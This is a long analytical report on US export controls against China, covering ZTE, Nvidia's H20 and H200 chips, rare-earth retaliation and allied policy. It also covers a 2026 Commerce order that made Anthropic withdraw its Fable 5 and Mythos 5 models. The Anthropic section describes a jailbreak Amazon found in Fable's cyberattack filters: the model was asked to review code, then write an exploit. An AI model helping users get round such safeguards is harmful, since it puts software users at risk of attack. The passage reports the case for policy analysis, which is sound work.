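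The sums were still small. The average penalty was 0.002 percent of a company's market value, or $2 million for a bank worth $100 billion. The bank would lose about another $12 million at 6.2 times the fine. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that such losses could deter other companies, but they did not measure whether those companies changed their behaviour.

Compliance spending is a rough measure of how seriously companies take the threat. American financial companies spent almost $46 billion in 2022 on complying with sanctions and overlapping rules, chiefly those against money laundering. Berkowitz and colleagues calculated that this was $11.1 million for each of 4,136 institutions. OFAC fined only ten financial companies that year, by an average of $3.3 million, which comes to roughly $8,000 per institution across all 4,136. An expected fine of that size clearly does not explain the spending.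 Companies also had to worry about other penalties and laws, and about losing business partners, so the spending does not show how much they feared OFAC in particular.

This research is hard to apply to ZTE or Nvidia because OFAC's fines are almost always final. OFAC announces a fine only when the case is over, and the company pays. The studies therefore measure how others respond to fines that the government kept in place.

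The Treasury, OFAC's parent department, has also reversed itself, which could allow a closer test. In 2018 it imposed sanctions on the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska. European governments lobbied against them, partly because his investments included an Irish alumina plant that the continent's car industry relied on. By January 2019 the Treasury had retreated, as Crippa and colleagues recount. Researchers could compare how companies dealt with other sanctioned oligarchs before the Deripaska sanctions, while they were in force and after the retreat. If companies became less cautious only after the retreat, that would be much better evidence than the studies of ordinary fines.

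### Asking companies directly

None of these studies asked companies what they expected. A survey could ask the same managers, before and after a reversal, how likely they thought a new restriction was, how long they expected it to last and what they thought relief would cost. The first round is needed because managers who already know how a dispute ended may wrongly remember having expected it. The survey would also need to question American suppliers and Chinese buyers separately, because a supplier might become more hopeful about licences while its customer became more determined to buy elsewhere.

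## Do governments expect controls to be traded, and do Chinese buyers return?

Governments leave more evidence of their expectations than companies do, because they publish rules, stop goods at the border and retaliate in public. If Beijing learned from American reversals to bargain, it should have answered new US controls more forcefully after a reversal than before. Another claim is that the first cut-off does the lasting damage, because a country that has lost American technology keeps paying for substitutes even after Washington relents. If so, China should have sped up its effort to replace American chips after each cut-off and continued it through the reversals, and Chinese buyers should have been slow to return.

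### Chinese chip policy before and after ZTE

China was already spending heavily on chips when BIS banned ZTE in April 2018. The government had set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. A year later it adopted Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed to make 70 percent of core components and basic materials at home within ten years. In 2016 Xi Jinping called dependence on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger.

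Xi returned to the subject in May 2018, while the ban was in force, telling Chinese scientists that the country could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging. But the ban seems to have had little effect on the fund's size. Six weeks before the ban, Bloomberg had reported that China was seeking up to 200 billion yuan for the fund's second phase, which eventually opened with 204 billion. ZTE's relief in July 2018 didn't shrink the fund either.

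| Big Fund phase | Capital | Main US restrictions since the previous phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | |
| October 2019 | 204 billion yuan | ZTE ban, Huawei listing |
| May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) | Rules on Huawei's foreign-made chips, then broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines |

The larger jump came after the broad controls of October 2022, which Rhodium Group credited with "turbocharging" China's self-reliance drive. The timing is consistent with that, but the fund raised money every five years and would probably have had a third phase anyway.

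China's chip output shows no clear break in 2018. The country's National Bureau of Statistics counted about 102 billion chips made there in 2014, 156 billion in 2017 and 451 billion in 2024. Output grew 15.5 percent a year before the ZTE ban and 16.3 percent a year after it. The count is a poor measure of self-reliance, though, because it includes foreign-owned factories and treats a washing machine's controller the same as an AI processor.

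Figures for AI chips would be more useful, but they are much less certain. BIS put Huawei's 2025 capacity at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, while other estimates that Rhodium Group cited ran to 700,000 or more. The higher estimates include chips built around parts that TSMC made in Taiwan and that Huawei obtained through two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir. Some of the apparent Chinese production was therefore foreign production that had evaded the controls. Nvidia, by comparison, had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips by July 2025.

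China can also hedge with software. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied interest in open AI models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's permission. They counted how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied projects related to language models. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference is one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks. It was largest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

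Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power after the 2022 controls. Their results are correlations, and Chinese open models were improving quickly in the same years, which would have attracted programmers anyway. China's five-year plans of 2016 and 2021 had already made technological self-reliance a priority. The study mainly covers times when Washington tightened its controls. Checking whether Chinese copying fell after Washington eased controls in July and December 2025 would be a better test of lasting hedging.

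The figures suggest that China's self-reliance drive began before the ZTE ban and grew fastest after controls that Washington kept in place. There is no sign that relief from controls slowed it.

### Beijing discourages the H20

Nvidia sold very few H20s after the United States agreed to license the chip again in July 2025. Rhodium Group had expected it to have no trouble finding buyers in the near term, because Chinese developers were used to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and Huawei's equivalent was much harder to use.

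Beijing moved quickly to discourage sales. On 31 July, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the coming licences, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator said it was concerned about features that could track a chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Officials later told large technology companies to halt their orders.

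The security complaint may have been partly a pretext, but it drew on a real debate in Washington. Rhodium Group described growing bipartisan support for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would have required chip companies to verify their products' locations through built-in tracking or regular inspections. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that American chips might later be made to report other information or perform other functions.

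Beijing had been lukewarm about the H20 even before Washington banned it. In 2024 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued energy-efficiency rules that technically excluded the chip, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese companies kept buying it in bulk, so officials can't have been enforcing the rules strictly. They began seriously discouraging purchases after Washington banned the chip and then reversed the ban.

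This is some of the best evidence that a cut-off hardens the target's policy, because the official preference for domestic chips was already on paper and officials then pushed it harder. But Huawei's chips were also getting better, and Lutnick had just made his "addicted" remark, so the cut-off may not be the only cause.

### Who turned the H200 away?

The H200 was a stronger test because Chinese chips could not yet match it for training AI models. In January 2026, the month BIS eased its licensing policy, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, according to *Export Controls*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Beijing also told technology companies to stop ordering them. It later let a handful of companies import some, but used informal guidance to keep the numbers down.

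By July Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of Nvidia chips for training, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, gives these details and the later stockpile figures. The table sets those figures beside the licensing totals Congress released in November, which also include some AMD chips.

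| Stage | Chips | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in US licence applications, to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Suppliers and their customers |
| Approved by BIS, to May 2026 | About 880,000 | Washington |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Beijing |
| Total imports Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | Beijing |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | Beijing |

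Beijing was much stricter than Washington. Its reported ceiling was less than a quarter of the number of chips BIS had approved. Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers by May, and even if each had received 10,000 chips, the total would have been only about 11 percent of the number approved. The figure for Hong Kong comes from two unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, but the gap would remain large even if that figure were much too high.

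Chinese companies still wanted the chips. One of the Reuters sources said that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Part of the rise reflects scarcity and strong worldwide demand for computing power, but sellers could not ask such prices if buyers had lost interest in Nvidia. Small quantities were also reaching the mainland through intermediaries.

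ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had meanwhile ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules. At list price the order was worth over $35 billion, about 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to October. Beijing could still block delivery, but companies determined to avoid American suppliers would probably not have placed the order.

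Beijing may object more to having H200s on the mainland than to Chinese companies using them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. If so, the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres threatened the overseas use that Beijing still allowed.

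A Chinese company and its government can disagree about buying an H200 even when both are acting sensibly. Suppose the chip is worth 3 units more to the company than the best Chinese alternative. The company would lose 5 in a new cut-off and puts the chance of one at 30 percent, so its expected loss is 1.5. That leaves an expected gain of 1.5, so it should buy. But each sale that a Chinese chipmaker loses also slows the improvement of Chinese chips, which costs other Chinese buyers, say, 2. The government has to count that loss, which the company can ignore, and for the country as a whole the purchase loses 0.5.

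With these numbers, the company keeps buying until it thinks a cut-off is 60 percent likely, while Beijing allows the import only if it thinks the likelihood is below 20 percent. A reversal that leaves another restriction looking fairly likely could therefore make Chinese companies willing to buy again while Beijing still objects, which is roughly what happened with the H200.

Beijing could have other reasons for holding back. It may want to protect Huawei's sales or be holding out for a better chip, or it might have doubted that the licences would last. All of these could be true even if the H20 ban changed no one's mind, and Chinese officials have not explained their reasoning in enough detail to show whether it did.

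### Magnets, design software and subsidiaries

Chinese officials were bargaining over American export controls while also discouraging companies from buying American chips. The 2025 exchanges began in April, when China answered new US tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. Xinhua reports that China also barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities that month.

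The US and China agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva in May. BIS then warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips, and Rhodium Group links that warning to China's decision to hold back rare-earth licences. Without those licences, factories around the world risked running out of magnets.

In late May BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, restricting their sales to China. Engineers can't lay out a modern chip without such software, so the restriction directly threatened Chinese design companies. Negotiators met in London in June, China began to approve more magnet exports, and BIS withdrew the software restriction in early July, about five weeks after imposing it.

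BIS escalated again on 29 September with the Affiliates Rule, which covers subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), they covered five more elements, some processing equipment, and products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Washington had also controlled foreign-made products in its 2020 measures against Huawei. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) adds that the October package covered some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

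After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. China also suspended an older ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in chips and weapons. By early December 2026, the measures stood as follows.

| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China: licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
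| China: controls on 16 American entities | April 2025 | Suspended until January 2027 |
| US: restriction on chip design software | May 2025 | Withdrawn in July 2025, with no public sign of a return |
| US: Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China: wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

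China thus kept one control in force after the exchanges, on the elements that had given it the most leverage. The evidence that the April licensing system is still in force comes from Global Rift, a small newsletter, though Reuters' description of the suspended rare-earth controls as the new ones is consistent with this.

The US has not dropped all of its measures either. BIS wrote that it would consider public comments on the Affiliates Rule in future rulemaking, so it evidently has not abandoned the idea. The November 2026 rule on remote access also tightened controls on chip design. According to Morrison Foerster, factories that handle chips for designers that lack US approval now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted.

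### Did the reversals teach China to bargain?

China seems to have learned in July 2025 that restricting rare earths could get US export controls eased. That month it saw Washington allow sales of the H20 and chip design software again while American factories were short of magnets. Three months later China used rare earths again, on a much larger scale, and within weeks Washington had put the Affiliates Rule on hold.

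However, China had been escalating for years before that, while the Biden administration was keeping its chip controls in place. After the administration's first broad controls in October 2022, China took about nine months to announce licensing for gallium and germanium exports. When Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, China announced controls on graphite three days later. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after new US controls. China took ten days to respond to the Affiliates Rule, longer than it took in October 2023 or December 2024.

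The scale did change in October 2025, but the H20 reversal is only one possible reason. China had just learned how quickly a magnet shortage could stop car factories, and it would have learned this even if Washington had never backed down. The Affiliates Rule also threatened far more Chinese companies than most earlier controls had. Beijing probably learned more about the strength of its own leverage than about the character of the American government, but it learned both within the same few months, so outsiders can't separate the two.

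China has since kept trying to bargain. In August 2026 it responded to restrictions from the US Federal Communications Commission and Department of Homeland Security with tighter controls on drone parts and other measures. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry urged the US to revoke its measures and promised more countermeasures if the US introduced new ones.

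The ministry responded similarly to the remote-access rule that November. It threatened countermeasures only if the United States persisted, and asked the United States to resume settling differences through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

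China then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of the gallium ban was due to expire on 27 November, and it could have let the ban return without announcing anything new. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026) reported on 24 November that the ministry had instead extended the suspension by two months. China would have had less reason to hold back if it had given up on getting the new rule changed. But it also benefits from the wider truce, which covers tariffs, so it might have extended the suspension even if it expected the rule to stay.

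Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought Beijing still saw room for a deal. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), she said Chinese officials blamed the latest controls partly on divisions inside the US administration. She advised them to "negotiate night and day" with its friendlier members before the G20 summit in December. If she read the officials correctly, they expect a control to last only while its supporters prevail in Washington.

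### Allies with controls of their own

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023 under pressure from Washington. They have an obvious grievance about the Nvidia reversals, because the United States began selling China more American chips while still asking them to give up machine sales. The Dutch company ASML, the largest supplier of such machines, earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26 and 36 percent of its revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In July 2025, the month Washington relented on the H20, Rhodium Group reported that BIS had drafted a measure that would force both countries to restrict servicing of machines already in China.

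There is little evidence that this grievance has changed allied policy. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has campaigned against the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would make allies match American controls on chipmaking machines or face US restrictions. In November 2026 he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). But his reported objections concern coercion and the Dutch economy, with no mention of the H20 or H200. ASML still expected about 20 percent of its sales that year to come from China, which would give a Dutch minister enough reason to object even without the grievance.

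The Netherlands has also kept cooperating with the US. In June 2026, Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, during the same Washington trip on which he lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

The Dutch seem to expect American enforcement to be negotiable. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that if the MATCH Act passes, they plan to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the European Union. However, allies have sought exemptions from American sanctions for decades, so this expectation may have little to do with the Nvidia reversal.

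The Affiliates Rule gave the Dutch a more direct reason for caution. It would have restricted Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent company was on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. The government said it had acted because of mismanagement at the company, not because of American pressure.

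China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in Europe began to run short of chips. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November, and the Dutch suspended their own order nine days later. Whatever its motive, the Dutch government had entered a damaging dispute with Beijing over a company that soon no longer faced the American restriction. Another ally might sensibly wait to see whether Washington keeps a new control before following it.

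Japan has said even less about its view. The MATCH Act would apply to its toolmakers too, but no prominent public statement from Tokyo links its controls to the H20 or H200 decisions. There is also no public sign that either country relaxed its controls on machines in response. Rhodium Group expected ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron to use the H20 reversal to argue for looser rules, on the grounds that restrictions only help Chinese toolmakers. Their governments may have resisted that argument because they share US security concerns, or because they fear how the US would respond if they loosened their rules.

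## Threats against AI developers: Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control to make Anthropic, an American AI company, withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut both down within hours of receiving a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and restored them on 1 July. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Other American developers were about to release powerful models, so the case is a rare chance to see how bystanders respond to a threat the government has just carried out.

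### Three days from release to shutdown

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share the same underlying system. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable was for the general public and had filters to block requests that might help a cyberattack.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration, and that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both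 models down, without explaining the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

The letter formally imposed only a licence requirement. It covered exports of the models to any destination and their release to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the main sentence, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users. In the letter, Commerce also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

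### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report on iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller public account the next day. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

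Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was serious. The company understood that the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same ones. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

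Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's allies and the administration also disagree about how much warning each side gave. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. Another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it. If so, Anthropic was in a similar position to Nvidia, which had designed the H20 to meet the published limits and lost its sales anyway. But officials could have cleared Fable in good faith and changed their minds when Amazon called, in which case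 Anthropic's mistake would have been arguing with them.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an is-informed letter, the same private instrument it had used against the H20. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order restricted foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

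A bigger problem is that someone who uses Fable never receives the model. They send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back, while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) stay on servers Anthropic controls. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein explained that this is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

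The government has some arguments on its side. Giving a foreign employee the weights probably counts as an export. Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers might count too, if they contained information needed to build controlled cyberattack tools. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, a practice Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of. The Harvard essay questions the distillation argument because BIS's rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

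The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic objected publicly but complied. Legal doubt probably does little to weaken such a threat in the short run, since few companies would risk criminal charges by defying an order that a court might uphold. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could interfere with those plans.

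### What Anthropic gave in return

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

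The main technical change was a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocks users' harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments expanded on testing that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years.

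Lutnick described the bargain more vaguely. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that he credited Anthropic in his letter with agreeing to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

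This was a better assurance than any Huawei received. Sacks said the day after the order that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Officials repeated the promise in the talks, according to Fortune (2026), and they kept it. But under the clause about changed circumstances, Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose access again.

### Compared with ZTE and Nvidia

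| | ZTE, 2018 | Nvidia's H20, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chinese buyer that had admitted lying to BIS | American supplier, over what its Chinese customers might do | American developer, over what foreign users might do |
| Speed | Major operations halted in under four weeks | Shipments stopped at once | All users cut off about five hours after the letter |
| Time to relief | 89 days | About three months to a promise of licences | 14 days for some Mythos users, 18 for the rest of the order |
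| Cost of relief | $1 billion, $400 million in escrow and a new board | An expected 15 percent of revenue, with little or nothing apparently paid | A new filter, early access for officials, and staff and computing power; no reported fee |
| Terms | Published | No published rule for the 15 percent | Government letters reached the press; Anthropic published its own commitments |

Anthropic was the easiest of the three companies to stop. ZTE could keep assembling phones until its parts ran out, and the H20s Nvidia had already delivered kept working. But a company that runs its model on servers it controls can cut off every customer in an evening, including American customers the order did not cover. Allied governments and companies also lost access, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

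BIS also used its fastest tool on an unusual target, an American company that no one had accused of an export violation. Meanwhile, as of July, it had not added a foreign party to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by CSIS's count.

Anthropic paid little money for relief from the order, but its other commitments may prove burdensome. ZTE's fine was a single payment, while Anthropic agreed to continuing government involvement in its releases. Another developer would also find it hard to estimate the burden of such a deal, because nobody has published how much computing power or staff time Anthropic promised.

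### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But four days before the letter, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

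On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes these statements and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

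A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. The denial may be legally accurate, but it is hard to reconcile with a company postponing its launch at the government's request and waiting for approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both concluded that the voluntary programme had become licensing in practice.

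The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis (Conner, 2026), listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether developers could still share models with other governments.

### What other developers could infer

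After 12 June, no American developer could reasonably doubt that Commerce was willing to shut off a model. In July, Kessler used the episode as an open threat. A congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary programme, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

OpenAI's limited release is the best evidence that another developer took the threat seriously. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. The inference is sensible, but OpenAI mentions only a government request in its quoted statements. The company already restricted access to its cybersecurity model, and it might have agreed to the request under the executive order alone.

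The timing also limits what the release can show about reversals. OpenAI agreed while Fable was still offline, so it was responding to a restriction that had not yet been reversed. A developer deciding in August would have known that Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks without a reported fine, and might have been more willing to refuse. But because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a later developer cooperated, or whether it did so willingly or under pressure.

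OpenAI waited 12 days for its go-ahead, and the controls on Fable lasted 18. If a day of delay and a day of shutdown do equal damage, then by a rough calculation waiting is worthwhile for a developer only if it makes a shutdown at least 67 percentage points less likely (12 ÷ 18). If a day of shutdown does three times the damage, because customers already rely on the model, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 22 points. A developer that expects controls to be lifted quickly may still prefer to cooperate, but only if it believes that cooperation protects it.

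An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. This gives developers a rough idea of when to contact officials, but because the terms are unpublished, they know much less about what happens next. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would get the order rescinded, who would decide and whether he had judged other models by the same standard. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked what guidance other developers could rely on. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If it is right, and officials treat a narrow jailbreak as sufficient grounds for an order, every powerful model is at risk of one, however carefully its developer tests it.

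Developers could also suspect that the order was partly political. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the blacklisting had been right. His remark does not show why Lutnick acted. But a rival might conclude that it was at less risk than Anthropic, or that it should avoid quarrelling with any part of the government, and neither conclusion would make its models more secure.

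The uncertainty seems to have changed some minds about regulation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June, parts of an industry that had welcomed Trump's light touch were longing for Biden-style rules. Anthropic asked for codified rules that apply equally to all leading developers, but this is weak evidence that the shutdown changed its view. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had already called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism.

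## Can law make a control harder to bargain away?

Codified rules of the kind Anthropic asked for would take away some of the broad discretion officials now have. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS write controls without public comment, change its licensing policy in a day and keep its licence files confidential. It also shields BIS from the usual lawsuit against a federal agency, in which a judge reviews whether the agency acted reasonably. Dong (2026) explains in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that courts can still hear claims that BIS broke a clear prohibition in the statute or violated the Constitution. But nobody can sue on the grounds that BIS gave up a control for a bad reason, so no court will decide whether getting rare-earth magnets justified giving up the control on H20 chips.

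Custom once gave security controls some protection from being bargained away. Former officials have pointed out that the United States used to refuse when China tried to negotiate over them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. But a president can abandon that custom without anyone's permission.

### The ban on licence fees

The August 2025 deal, which was meant to give the government 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China, seems to break one of the few clear prohibitions on BIS. The Act bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a licence. Dong argued that a share of the revenue is such a fee because it applies to the sales that the licences authorise.

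The Constitution also bans taxes on goods exported "from any State", and the Supreme Court enforces this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, even though Congress had approved the charge as a "user fee", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* A genuine user fee pays for a government service and roughly matches its cost. A 15 percent charge would raise $1.5 million on sales of $10 million and $150 million on sales of $1 billion, though the paperwork would be much the same. Nvidia's consent cannot make an unconstitutional tax lawful, according to a legal blog post published by Reason (2025).

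The best defence on the constitutional point is that the chips never entered the United States. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* noted that many of them ship from Taiwan, so they are arguably not exports "from any State". Dong accepted that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

The Taiwan argument does not address the statute's ban on fees. The government could respond to that ban by saying that the payment had no formal link to the licences, because a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list it as a condition. But then Nvidia could presumably have kept its licences without paying. Morales reported in Tom's Hardware that the White House was still working out whether the deal was legal after announcing it.

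### A tariff on chips passing through

For the H200, the government replaced the share of revenue with a 25 percent import tariff on chips that stop in the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has long accepted that this includes charging importers. In February 2026 it ruled that the law on emergency economic powers does not authorise tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232. The government can therefore say that Nvidia pays a duty under trade law but no fee for its licence under export law.

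Opponents can reply that the tariff has little to do with imports. Trump's proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups and many other domestic uses, so the tariff may fall only on chips bound for China. Those chips enter the United States only because BIS requires the testing. The Congressional Research Service observed that critics might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law permits the opposite.

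Defenders could answer that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company can avoid it by making its chips in the United States. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision may have made them less likely to do so.

Routing the chips through the United States helps the government's case on the fee ban but hurts its case under the Constitution, which bans taxes on exports. An H200 leaves for China from an American laboratory, so the government can no longer argue that the chip ships from Taiwan. A court would have to decide whether the import charge is in effect a tax on exports. Dong thought it was, citing a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on insurance for export voyages because it fell on the process of exporting.

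### Who would sue?

Nvidia has the most obvious grievance but little reason to sue, because the government might refuse the licences if it could not collect the money. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the Act forbids such payments. They asked only to see company records, so even a victory would leave the arrangement in place.

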